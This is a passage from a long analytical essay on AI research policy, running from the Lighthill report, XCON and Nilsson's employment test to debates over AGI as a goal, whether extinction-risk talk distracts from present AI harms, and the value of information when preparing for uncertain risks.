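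Lighthill's main technical objection was the combinatorial explosion. A program that considers *n* options at each of *r* steps has *nʳ* sequences to search. If a game offers 30 moves at every turn, looking six turns ahead produces 729 million sequences, and looking twelve turns ahead produces more than 500 million billion. Programs coped only when people gave them detailed knowledge of the subject, as with DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of molecules from mass spectrometer measurements. Lighthill concluded that researchers would do best by working closely with the industry or science that needed the result.

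He also applied a version of the important-and-knowable rule. Some scientists had told him that machines might be more intelligent than people by 2000. He would look 25 years ahead, but he considered anything beyond the end of the century "too uncertain to justify mentioning" and based no research advice on it.

Lighthill was right that nobody would build a general-purpose intelligence in the 20th century. His predictions about specialised systems were less accurate. He thought that recognising handwritten characters was "completely out of reach", yet by the late 1990s banks were using neural networks to read the handwritten amounts on millions of cheques. Those networks learned from examples, whereas he had expected progress to come from human knowledge written into programs. His forecast also ended with the century, although the younger applicants would still be working after that.

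### Why the critics wanted research without a product

Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, replied that the research Lighthill disliked had its own aim of finding the general principles behind intelligent behaviour. He argued that engineers would not do this work, because people under pressure to produce something practical rightly choose the cheapest solution and then have no time to develop ideas that would help with other problems. Landing an aircraft automatically, for example, takes a fairly simple device that follows a beam, not one with a pilot's intelligence. Sutherland therefore thought it "would be a disaster" to support automation alone.

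Roger Needham, a computer scientist at Cambridge, mostly agreed with Lighthill. He argued that AI researchers were taking credit for techniques that other programmers had used for years, and that "AI" was too vague a label to have a policy about. He accepted that these researchers had found one general principle, a theorem by Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael, but doubted that there were many more.

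The theorem concerned A*, a search method that the three devised in the 1960s while working on Shakey, a robot that pushed boxes around rooms in a Californian laboratory. To find a route, A* adds the distance already travelled to an estimate of the distance left, and always extends the route with the lowest total. If the estimate is never too high, the route it finds is the shortest. Shakey did no useful work, but programmers have since used A* in video games and route planning. One success doesn't prove that the robot was a good investment, but a funder who insisted on a commercial use would probably not have paid for it.

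John McCarthy, the American computer scientist who gave AI its name, made a similar case to Sutherland's in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"*. He objected that Lighthill had left no place for the field's main scientific activity, the study of problem-solving apart from its applications and from how it occurs in animals. Lighthill had praised a conventional aircraft landing system with a failure rate below one in ten million. McCarthy pointed out that such a system has radio signals for its position and a straight runway that is sure to be clear, while landing on a dirt strip that might have cows or potholes would require AI.

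McCarthy also criticized his own side. He said many researchers got a computer to do something new and published the result without explaining how the program worked, which he called the "look ma, no hands" disease. Others kept inventing general schemes for intelligence and promising too much for them. He expected one of these schemes to prove adequate eventually, but did not say when.

According to an overview of the affair, Lighthill's survey caused a massive loss of confidence in AI among British academics and funders that lasted almost a decade. It is hard to say what Britain lost, since Sutherland had already judged that much of its research was seven years behind the American laboratories. But Geoffrey Hinton, who took his doctorate at Edinburgh in the 1970s, had trouble funding his neural-network research in Britain and moved to the United States. Lighthill had seen some value in neural-network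 models as brain research, so the general loss of confidence may have done more damage than his specific advice.

### Missions for the US military

In the United States, most public money for AI came from the Defense Department, chiefly its research agency DARPA, according to the National Academies' *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In the 1960s the agency gave a few universities large grants with broad aims. In 1969 Congress passed the Mansfield Amendment. KubeDojo's *The Cold War Blank Check* explains that the amendment made it harder to spend defence money on research without showing its military relevance.

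The same disagreement arose inside DARPA in the early 1980s, when it was planning a large programme called Strategic Computing. Good Science Project's *The Autonomous Land Vehicle, Pilot's Associate, and Battle Management* describes how Robert Kahn, who led DARPA's computing research, thought technical progress was too uncertain for anyone to promise particular applications. Robert Cooper, the DARPA director who persuaded Washington to fund the programme, also knew the work was uncertain, but he was willing to name three applications: a vehicle that would drive itself, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help commanders manage a battle.

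Kahn was right that nobody could safely promise these applications, and the Army didn't get a self-driving vehicle in the 1980s. But the money helped pay for research at Carnegie Mellon University, where a team reported in 1989 that a small neural network could steer a van after training on simulated road images. The team later trained the network by having it observe a human driver. DARPA has since credited its research with leading to self-driving cars, according to Engineer Live's *Massive AI investment announced*. The agency has an interest in making that claim, and other people did much of the later work. Still, in this case the funding supported useful research even though it missed its stated goal.

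### XCON's savings and upkeep

The best-known useful system of the period was XCON, which John McDermott and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon built for the computer manufacturer Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC). DEC's customers chose from tens of thousands of parts, and their orders sometimes left out an essential part or combined parts that didn't work together. McDermott's group built XCON because DEC's technical editors, who checked the orders by hand, couldn't keep up. XCON was an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human specialists. One rule might be that an order with a certain disk drive also needs a certain cable.

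Time's *Putting Knowledge to Work* reported that the expert system XCON configured almost every computer DEC sold and saved the company $25 million a year. But those savings had to cover growing upkeep. Polit, a member of DEC's AI staff, recalls in *R1 And Beyond* that the system had about 750 rules when it was delivered in 1980 and grew to 2,500 within a few years. Nobody on the first maintenance team knew the programming language, and the team needed about a year and a lot of help from the university to take over. DEC later trained its maintenance staff with a 14-week course and a nine-month apprenticeship. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

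*Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that XCON had 6,200 rules by 1987 and that about half of them changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. The system still worked well but was getting harder to change, so DEC designed a new language and began to rewrite XCON. When a system has only the knowledge that people enter, someone has to update it for every new product.

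Many other companies bought expert systems, with less success. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, followed up the first commercial ones and found that a market once forecast at $4 billion was actually about a tenth that size. Most of the systems fell into disuse between 1987 and 1992, while about a third continued to thrive. The main causes of failure were that users didn't accept the systems, developers left, companies changed their priorities, and some struggled to move from building a system to maintaining it. Technical and economic problems mattered less. Gill's findings suggest that a system can meet its targets and still fail as a product, so aiming for usefulness doesn't guarantee a useful system.

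XCON also depended on research that was not aimed at a product. McDermott's team wrote it in a language based on "productions", or if-then rules. A few years earlier, McCarthy had tentatively listed Carnegie Mellon's work on productions among overambitious general schemes for intelligence. Productions failed as a general scheme but worked very well for checking computer orders.

One of DEC's AI groups had to get its money from other departments, and Polit says this favoured short projects over work that could have supported many applications. He and some colleagues then reorganised the company's AI research so that a central group could choose its projects more freely. Sutherland had predicted much the same problem in 1972.

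### When researchers avoided the phrase "human-level AI"

After the expert-system boom, many researchers began calling their work machine learning, data mining or knowledge-based systems, partly to avoid being taken for dreamers. In 1995 Nilsson, one of the inventors of A*, wrote that the field had moved away from general problem-solvers towards programs that performed well in one speciality. He thought it was about to return to general programs, which would use the specialised ones as tools, as people do. Today's AI agents do much the same when they use a calculator or a search engine.

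Andrew Ng, who now advises businesses to build for the next six to twelve months, was one of the few who held on to the older aim of general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence*, his letter to readers, describes how he helped organise a workshop on human-level AI at a leading machine-learning conference nearly 17 years earlier, when the subject was already controversial. He calls AGI one of the grandest challenges of our time. He thinks hype from entrepreneurs later drove many respectable scientists away from the subject, as false hopes of cold fusion had done in physics. He was glad when the hype died down, because the work became easier to do.

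Ng's letter shows that a person can want less talk about AGI but more research towards it. He missed the days when a larger share of deep-learning researchers, though still very few, studied algorithms that might imitate how the brain learns. Deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers, is the basis of today's leading models.

### Nilsson's employment test

Nilsson seems to have anticipated his colleagues' reaction when he titled a 2005 paper *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence? Be Serious!* In it, he proposed replacing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation, with an "employment test". To pass, AI programs "must be able to perform the jobs ordinarily performed by humans", as quoted in Foresight Institute's *Robo Habilis*. Progress towards human-level AI would be measured by the proportion of the kinds of job people do that machines could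 do acceptably.

MIRI's *What is AGI?* (2013) points out that Nilsson later relaxed the wording, so that a program needs only the potential to automate a job. The change is sensible because employers don't always use a machine that could do the work. A restaurant, for example, may keep its waiters because customers like them. The sample jobs in Nilsson's lecture slides include receptionist, financial examiner and computer programmer, but also housekeeping cleaner and roofer's helper, so a program that can only do desk work could not pass.

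A score for the share of jobs that machines can do depends on whether it counts kinds of job or workers. If machines can do only one of ten kinds of job, but that kind employs half of all workers, the score is 10% by kind of job and 50% by worker. Jobs also disappear once machines do them, which changes the list of jobs.

Nilsson's proposal appeals to both sides of the dispute, because its final aim is as ambitious as anyone's, but each job added to the score is worth money on its own. He wanted to reach that aim with a general system that people could teach a new job, as they teach an employee, rather than by automating jobs one at a time. A company could in theory raise its score with thousands of separate expert systems, but if they needed as much upkeep as XCON, it might have to revise half the rules in each of them every year. The OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 1* similarly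 argues that AI needs general abilities to compete economically with human labour, because the tasks people do are changing ever faster.

Many later definitions of AGI resemble Nilsson's test. OpenAI's 2018 charter refers to systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The roboticist Rodney Brooks found human-level intelligence too vague a goal, so he made it concrete with two jobs, caring for an elderly person at home and planning the logistics of a service. He would expect an AGI to do both as well as a person could. *Beyond the Turing Test*, from Am I Stronger Yet?, reduces the question to whether an AI can "hold down a job". Hong's trial of AI models on real work at Epoch AI was in effect a small employment test.

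Some of these definitions lack what made Nilsson's useful. Tech Policy Press' *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent* objects that "systems that can replace human beings in cognitively demanding jobs" could describe calculators and automatic telephone switchboards. Nilsson's fraction avoids this problem because a switchboard can do only one job out of thousands. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed on a definition further from his, under which OpenAI will have achieved AGI when its systems can generate at least $100 billion in profits. Google's parent company made about that much in 2024, mostly from advertising, so a business can reach the figure without anything like general intelligence.

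4gravitons' *AGI Is an Economic Term, Not a Computer Science Term* (2025) argues that computer science gives no clear meaning to general intelligence. In one sense computers are already general, because with enough memory and time they can run any algorithm. A definition of what people want from AGI has to come from outside computer science, and paid work is an obvious candidate. But defining AGI by paid work is a choice about what matters, since wages don't measure the value of raising a child or understanding a disease that affects only poor people.

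### The case against AGI as a guiding goal

In 2025 sixteen researchers from universities, companies and nonprofits argued that the field should drop AGI as its "north-star goal". Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025), in *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, describe six traps that make it harder to choose good goals, and argue that talk of AGI makes each one worse:

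- **Illusion of consensus.** People use the word "AGI" as if they agreed on its meaning, and so never discuss what they actually want.
- **Supercharging bad science.** Vague concepts lead to claims that no experiment could refute. For example, some researchers credited a model with "imagination" because it could link objects to a wider visual context.
- **Presuming value-neutrality.** Researchers treat a goal as purely technical when it also depends on political or ethical choices.
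- **Goal lottery.** Money, fashion or luck decides which goals people pursue, as when researchers chase top scores on popular tests that say little about real use.
- **Generality debt.** Developers rely on a system's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for. "Generality" has at least eight meanings in machine learning, and most papers don't say which they intend.
- **Normalised exclusion.** The people whom AI will affect, experts in other subjects and researchers without huge computing budgets have little say in the goals.

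They recommend that researchers state specific goals, pursue many goals by many methods, and include more communities and disciplines in choosing the goals. The second recommendation would mean spreading computing power more evenly instead of putting most of it into AGI. If the field must have one overall goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

Near-term advocates can use some of these arguments, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues do not share their position. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI for reducing scientific and social questions to economic ones. The goal lottery could affect the pursuit of a profitable product as easily as a plan to build AGI.

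The strongest reply is that the field could define AGI better instead of dropping it. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed levels of AGI, modelled on the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which separate questions about ability from questions about risk. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that such efforts may avoid some of the traps. But they argue that people usually adopt AGI as a goal because they want a single vision for the whole field, which conflicts with having many goals, and that the term is now too hyped for careful definitions to fix. The second point is a prediction about how people will use the term. Nilsson's test suggests that a definition can be ambitious and still specific enough to measure.

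Tom Phillips made a more practical complaint in his essay *AGI fantasy is a blocker to actual engineering* (2025). He thinks technologists should solve problems effectively, with little waste and without harming people or the environment. But companies that believe they are building AGI can excuse almost any waste or harm by weighing it against an enormous imagined benefit. Phillips would drop that belief and judge each model as a solution to a particular problem, for which a smaller, purpose-built model would often be enough.

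For a single large task, Phillips is often right. Suppose a purpose-built model costs $50,000 to develop and 0.1 cents per document to run, while a general model needs no development and costs 1 cent per document. The purpose-built model saves 0.9 cents per document, so it recovers its development cost after about 5.6 million. Building it would save money for a firm that sorts 10 million documents but not for one that sorts 100,000. Most firms have many small tasks and few enormous ones, which favours the general model even by Phillips's method, unless its harms to others are large enough to change the result.

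That comparison starts with the general model already built. Someone first had to spend a great deal of money on it without knowing which tasks it would be good at.

### Which aim produced useful systems

Aiming at useful systems does not seem to be the best way to get them, because most of the leading products of 2026 did not come from companies that set out to automate office work or programming. DeepMind's founders set out to build general intelligence in 2010, and OpenAI's did so in 2015. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. The general models these laboratories developed are now the basis of the tools people buy for coding and office work.

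OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, to predict the next fragment of text rather than to do any particular job. It found that the model could translate, answer questions and write simple code after seeing a few examples. OpenAI then trained a version on public code, and that version became the basis of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Kite, a start-up that had worked on such an assistant since 2014, closed in 2022. It had half a million users but couldn't get them to pay, and its founder thought that building a good enough tool might cost more than $100 million.

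General models have also caught up with some specialised ones. In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg announced a language model trained on a huge collection of financial documents. Researchers found that OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special financial training, did better than Bloomberg's model on several tasks. Bloomberg's model was smaller and cheaper to train, so this was not a fair comparison of the two aims, but a customer choosing between the models would still care about the results.

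Specialised systems still outperform general ones in some areas. Chess programs play far better than general language models. AlphaFold, which led to a Nobel Prize in 2024, was built only to predict the shapes of proteins, though its developer, DeepMind, had declared general intelligence as its aim. A laboratory's aim therefore doesn't determine the breadth of its products, and funders can't assume the two will match.

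There is also a good case that much of the progress credited to AGI laboratories came from work with practical goals and did not require anyone to aim at AGI. Neural networks became popular after one won an image-recognition contest in 2012, running on chips developed for video games. In 2017, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, and tested it mainly on standard machine translation benchmarks.

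Usefulness to customers also shaped the models. In 2022 OpenAI used people's ratings to train a version of GPT-3 to follow instructions. The raters preferred the answers of a trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Since then customers have paid for part of the computing, and laboratories have trained their models heavily on programming, where tests can check the answers and companies will pay for them. The Algorithmic Bridge argues that AI companies now care most about keeping users, then about making money from them, and only then about solving deep problems. That describes some consumer products better than it describes the work in mathematics.

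Counting only OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic also makes the pursuit of general intelligence look more successful than it was. Cyc, a project that began in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing down millions of facts, never came close to general intelligence. OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence* describes companies, now forgotten by most people, whose founders argued that even a 1% chance of AGI would make the companies valuable. To settle the matter, someone would have to give two laboratories the same money and staff but different aims, and nobody has done this.

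The evidence counts against the claim that aiming at useful systems produces the most useful ones. That policy works well for a year or two, as it did when DEC set out to fix its ordering problem. Over decades, the most useful systems have come from general methods, developed through research begun without a product in mind, and from pressure by customers and tests to make those methods work. Deep learning might not have survived if every funder had followed the market, because industry preferred expert systems for years. It might also have taken longer to become useful if nobody had wanted to translate documents or read cheques.

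This history supports Blili-Hamelin and colleagues' advice to pursue many approaches more than it supports their advice to set specific goals. In 1973 hardly anyone could have predicted that neural networks would become the most successful approach, so it was worth continuing to pursue several. But if a funder had required OpenAI to specify which tasks GPT-3 was for, its developers could not have answered until they had built it.

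## Whether talk of the far future draws attention from present problems

The near-term argument depends on the premise that attention to one question takes attention away from another. Many critics of AI companies agree, though they are less interested in useful skills than Chin or Ng are. They want people to attend to harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions, fake sexual images and lost jobs, and they think talk of AGI and extinction distracts from these harms.

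The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It argues that AGI is so vague and absolute a goal that it takes priority over every other aim. It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate because he thought people would not work together to solve climate change and AGI had the best chance of solving it. The institute also argues that a race to AGI gives governments an excuse to do nothing about present systems. It thinks warnings of extinction help the industry as much as promises do, because they make flawed products look all-powerful.

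In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) writes that tobacco companies answered evidence of harm by asking for more research, while AI executives answer it by talking about future dangers. In September 2023, the president of the European Commission repeated the executives' warning about extinction and praised the voluntary rules that AI companies had designed in the United States. A few months later, according to Kayser-Bril, she pushed to weaken much of the EU's AI Act. This sequence is consistent with Kayser-Bril's argument, but it doesn't prove that the warning changed her mind.

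Andrew Ng, in an interview summarised in The AI Wire's *Andrew Ng* (2026), accused a handful of large laboratories of having been "very loud voices of fear-mongering around AI". A company that has spent billions on a model loses out when someone releases a similar one for free, and regulation would cost newcomers more than they could easily afford. Ng thinks the fear leads to too much regulation, while the AI Now Institute and Kayser-Bril think it leads to too little. Both views could be partly right if the fear produced weak rules that only large companies could afford to follow.

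These critics are making three separate claims:

- People who hear about future dangers care less about present harms.
- Money, researchers and legislators' time move from present harms to future ones.
- AI companies gain from the talk.

A company could attract investors by talking about AGI without anyone forgetting about bias, so each claim needs its own evidence.

### Headlines about extinction

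Two political scientists at the University of Zurich tested whether reading about AI's existential risks makes people care less about its present harms (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). They ran three online experiments from February to June 2024 with 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. In each experiment, one group read five headlines and opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

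Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows the effect of the extinction headlines on these ratings. An asterisk marks effects that remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
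| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28* | Not asked | +0.25* |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harms | 1–5 | +0.18* | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

If the headlines had distracted people, the ratings of immediate harms would have fallen, but only the impact rating in the second study did, by 0.42 points. That fall narrowly missed significance after the correction (*P* = 0.051), and in the third study the same rating rose slightly. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the true effect in the third study was probably between a fall of 0.2 and a rise of 0.4 points, so a fall as large as the second study's is unlikely. But the third study had no British participants, so the headlines may still have had that effect in Britain.

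The experiments are good evidence that a few headlines don't make people forget about bias or job losses, but weaker evidence about the effect of years of such coverage. Participants could also rate both extinction and bias 9 out of 10, whereas people have limited time to campaign against either. The first two studies also had participants rank the risks, which forces a choice, but the published article concentrates on the ratings. A commenter on *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* pointed out that Hoes and Gilardi did not test the reverse effect, in which worrying about present harms makes people care less about future ones.

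Later studies examined which AI risks would move people to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk had the least in every demographic group. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* describes a randomised trial from March 2026 in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Extinction again scored lowest, at 14 out of 100. Neither study measured whether one worry replaces another, but a message that moves so few people to act is unlikely to draw many away from other causes.

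Trippenbach and colleagues want governments to reduce the risk of extinction, but they advise campaigners to talk about jobs and children because those topics work better. If campaigners took this advice, concern about the far future would lead to more talk about present problems.

Some campaigners turn discussion of present problems towards the far future. In early 2026 many people were discussing sexual images that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had made of real people without their consent. In *AI Doomer Doublethink*, Internet of Bugs complains that several programmes responded by interviewing the head of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, who tried to change the subject to extinction. Interviews have a fixed length, so talking about extinction left less time to discuss the images.

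### Conference papers and grants

The charge is stronger when it concerns research. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences. Papers on AI safety rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, overtaking papers on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Ethics papers stayed between 5% and 7%. But the conferences accepted almost three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so the number of ethics papers must have at least roughly doubled.

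Ethics research therefore lost its lead but did not shrink. It might have grown faster if safety research had not attracted some of the same students, but we can't tell from a count of papers. The safety category also covers misuse and security, so not all of its growth reflects interest in the far future.

Silva and Oduro are more concerned about what safety researchers leave out. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mention race and none makes it a central subject. Silva and Oduro find a similar gap in the safety frameworks that leading developers publish, which commit a company to act when a model reaches a dangerous level of ability. Most set no such threshold for racial discrimination, though NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks do cover discriminatory outcomes. If companies come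 to check their models mainly for "safety", what they count as safety will affect people now.

Philanthropic funding has shifted faster than published research. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports that the grant-maker, formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety and related work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to commit over $1 billion in 2026. MacArthur Foundation's *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI* announces a five-year, $500 million fund from ten foundations to address AI's effects on work, education, democracy and the arts. Spread evenly, the fund would provide $100 million a year, less than a tenth of what Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026. This comparison covers only part of the funding, since governments, universities and companies also pay for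 research on both kinds of harm.

Present problems with AI lose this money only if it would otherwise have gone to them. Coefficient Giving's funds come mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and its other causes include global health and farm animal welfare. If the money had not gone to AI safety, it might well have gone to those causes rather than to work on biased algorithms. Coefficient Giving says its spending on those other causes is also growing significantly. It also hopes to persuade staff at leading AI companies to start safety projects, in which case the companies would lose those staff.

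### What state legislators discuss

There is little sign that talk of extinction is crowding out attention to present harms in American state legislatures, where limited time should make any such effect visible. Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating AI*, read the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. None of the reports discussed AI pursuing its own goals against human ones, while 61% discussed discrimination or toxic content and 44% discussed misinformation.

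State bills and laws follow the same pattern. Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State AI* (2025) classified that year's state bills affecting private companies. Frontier and foundation models, the most capable general systems, accounted for 2.9% of the bills and AI safety for 5.4%, compared with 14.6% for government use of AI, 11.7% for high-risk decisions and 9.6% for employment. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Babwah Brennen, 2026) reports that states had passed 109 AI laws that year by 1 July. Fourteen of them dealt with companion chatbots, while only one state, Illinois, was about to adopt a full safety law for frontier models.

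A count of laws is an imperfect measure of how legislators spend their time, since one disputed bill can take more debate than a dozen easy ones. MultiState's *2025 State of State AI Policy* counts 144 new state laws in 2025, and the two that made headlines were the frontier safety laws of California and New York. National leaders may also behave differently from state legislators. Even so, it is hard to find present harms that states neglected because they were working on superintelligence.

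Protection against some present harms has weakened for reasons other than talk of the far future. Babwah Brennen describes a near-total collapse of broad state laws against algorithmic discrimination in 2026, after the Trump administration threatened to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome. Migineishvili and colleagues found that committee reports discussed AI's benefits in far more depth than its risks and listed no risks for farming. In those reports, present harms competed for attention with hopes of economic growth.

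Attention to one kind of danger can even help with the other. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who has often criticised hype about AI, publicly admitted that he had been wrong about the distraction argument. He thinks safety and ethics groups have often benefited from each other since President Biden's 2023 executive order, although they seldom work together. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, also conclude that attention is not always zero-sum, but they accept that some trade-offs remain. For instance, money a developer spends on removing biased text from training data may do little to prevent a catastrophe. Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, so readers may want to check the paper's reasoning with particular care.

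### Who gains from each view

The AI Now Institute argues that the promise of AGI persuades investors to keep paying for data centres. That is plausible, but it is harder to show that warnings of extinction have the same effect. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but Swoboda and colleagues argue that the simpler explanation is ChatGPT, whose success could have increased both investment and fear of extinction.

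The evidence for Ng's claim about regulation is also mixed. OpenAI had opposed earlier state bills on frontier safety but endorsed the Illinois bill, which adds compulsory outside audits, according to Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026). This fits Ng's claim, since an established company can afford audits more easily than a newcomer. But OpenAI may also have preferred a common standard to a different law in every state. A reputation for building dangerous machines can also harm a company. Babwah Brennen notes that the Trump administration has recently restricted or delayed the release of leading models on national security grounds.

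People who favour a near-term focus have interests of their own. Ng runs several AI businesses, and he announced a new tutoring organisation in the same interview where he accused the laboratories of spreading fear. Vendors gain when customers believe they must learn AI quickly. New Jersey's committee wrote that the learning curve was too steep for the state to delay adopting generative AI. Of the 35 outsiders who informed its work, 19 came from industry, including Microsoft.

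Researchers and campaigners also need funders. The AI Now Institute was one of nine groups to receive $500,000 from the ten-foundation fund, according to Causeartist's *Humanity AI Awards $18M to Shape AI for the Public Good*. Safety organisations receive much larger sums from people who take long-range risk seriously. Coefficient Giving's staff recommended $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which measures AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for the safety laboratory Redwood Research. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, will give $250 million to AI safety in 2026. Some groups meant to check on the laboratories may therefore come to depend financially on the success of one of them.

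### How much a motive counts

If everyone in the dispute has something to gain, motives alone can't show who is right, but they do affect how strongly a claim counts as evidence. For example, a listener might think there is a 10% chance that a laboratory is close to AGI before the laboratory announces that it is. If the laboratory would have been just as likely to announce this when it wasn't true, the listener's estimate should stay at 10%, not fall to zero. If it would have been half as likely to announce this when it wasn't true, the odds double from 1:9 to 2:9, and the estimate rises to about 18%.

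Kayser-Bril's comparison with tobacco is useful. Cigarette executives had an obvious motive to cast doubt on the evidence, which was a good reason to distrust them. But people know that smoking causes cancer because researchers studied smokers. Likewise, the AI Now Institute weakens the laboratories' claims more by citing a survey of AI researchers than by pointing out who profits. In that survey, from early 2025, 76% of nearly 500 researchers thought that scaling up current methods was unlikely to produce AGI. Later results can support or contradict their judgement, whoever paid for the work.

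Interests can also mislead people by affecting which true things they hear. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) examined about 49,800 papers and found that researchers increasingly cite work funded by large technology companies, even as the presence of that work at the top conferences declines. Even if all the funded work is accurate, its readers could still miss questions that the companies had no reason to fund.

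A speaker's stake in a claim matters less when listeners can test the claim themselves. A worker can test Ng's advice to learn AI tools by using them on a few real tasks, and Ng's income from courses won't change the result. Outsiders can't test a laboratory's account of how fast its private research is moving, so they have to rely more on people who have seen the evidence, as with METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic.

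## Deciding before the answer is known

People who can't check a laboratory's account of its private research may have to act before they learn whether the account is true. Near-term advocates think they gain nothing by studying that question first. The third step of the advocates' argument is that a question improves a decision only if somebody can answer it.

Suppose, using invented figures, that an accident with advanced AI would cost a country £50 billion, and that preparing for it would halve the loss, saving £25 billion. Let *p* be the probability that the accident happens after the preparation is ready and within the period the government is planning for. Preparing then saves £25*p* billion on average. The break-even probability is the value of *p* at which this saving equals the cost of preparing.

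If preparing costs £1 billion, the break-even probability is 1/25, or 4%. If it costs £10 billion, it is 40%. The table shows what two ministers who disagree about *p* should do, and their average gain or loss from preparing:

| Cost of preparing | Break-even probability | Minister who says 10% | Minister who says 60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| £1 billion | 4% | Prepare (gain of £1.5 billion) | Prepare (gain of £14 billion) |
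| £10 billion | 40% | Don't prepare (loss of £7.5 billion) | Prepare (gain of £5 billion) |

At the lower cost, the ministers can agree on what to do without settling their dispute. They still have to think about the question enough to know that *p* is above 4%, but that is much easier than working out exactly what *p* is. At the higher cost, the right choice depends on which minister is closer to the truth.

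### What it is worth to learn more

The value of information is how much better we expect a decision to turn out if we learn something before making it. Suppose preparing costs £10 billion and the government thinks *p* is equally likely to be 10% or 70%. The average is 40%, the break-even probability, so the government expects to gain nothing whether it prepares or not.

Suppose a study could show which figure is right. If it is 70%, the government prepares and gains £17.5 billion − £10 billion = £7.5 billion on average. If it is 10%, the government keeps its money and gains nothing. Before the study, each result is equally likely, so the study is worth half of that £7.5 billion, or £3.75 billion, even though it can't show whether the accident will happen. If preparing cost only £1 billion, the same study would be worth nothing, because the government would prepare whatever the result.

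Real research is seldom so decisive. If the study gives the right figure only seven times in ten, a finding of 70% should move the government's estimate to 52%, and a finding of 10% should move it to 28%. The government would prepare only after the first result, gaining £3 billion on average, which makes the study worth £1.5 billion. A study that is right half the time is worth nothing, because its findings should not change the estimate.

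The second step of the near-term argument passes this test, because the study was valuable only when it could change a decision. The third step fails if an answer must be a settled yes or no.

### Why the time needed to prepare matters

Lead time, the time between starting a preparation and having it ready, can make *p* much lower than the chance of the accident. An official might give a 40% chance that the accident will come within 5 years, a 30% chance that it will come in 5 to 20 years, and a 30% chance that it will come later or never. If the preparation takes 5 years and the government plans for 20, *p* is only 30%. If engineers could have it ready in one year, and the chance of an accident in that year was 5%, *p* would be 65%. At a cost of £10 billion, only the one-year version is worth buying.

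Expecting an accident sooner can therefore be a reason to spend less on slow preparations. If the official now sees a 60% chance of an accident within five years and only a 10% chance in the following fifteen, *p* for the five-year version falls to 10%. For the one-year version, *p* stays at 65% if the chance of an accident in the first year is still 5%. People who argue only about whether AGI is "near" miss this difference between slow and fast preparations.

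Some choices are also irreversible. A government can't recover £10 billion spent on a preparation nobody needs, which is a reason to wait for better information. But it can't recover lost time either, which is a reason to start a five-year project before that information arrives.

The government can sometimes reduce both problems by dividing the work. Suppose it spends £1 billion on designs now, learns in the meantime whether *p* is 10% or 70%, and spends the other £9 billion only if it is 70%. It has an even chance of gaining £7.5 billion or losing £1 billion, an average gain of £3.25 billion. Committing the whole £10 billion at the start would gain nothing on average. The plan works only if the government learns something about *p* during the design stage.

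### Replacing encryption before it fails

Computer security has a well-developed example of preparing for an event with no known date. Much of the encryption that protects payments and messages relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers can't solve in a useful amount of time. A large enough quantum computer could solve them, but nobody knows when one will exist. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that organisations must replace this encryption before then, and even sooner if they hold information that has to stay secret for a long time.

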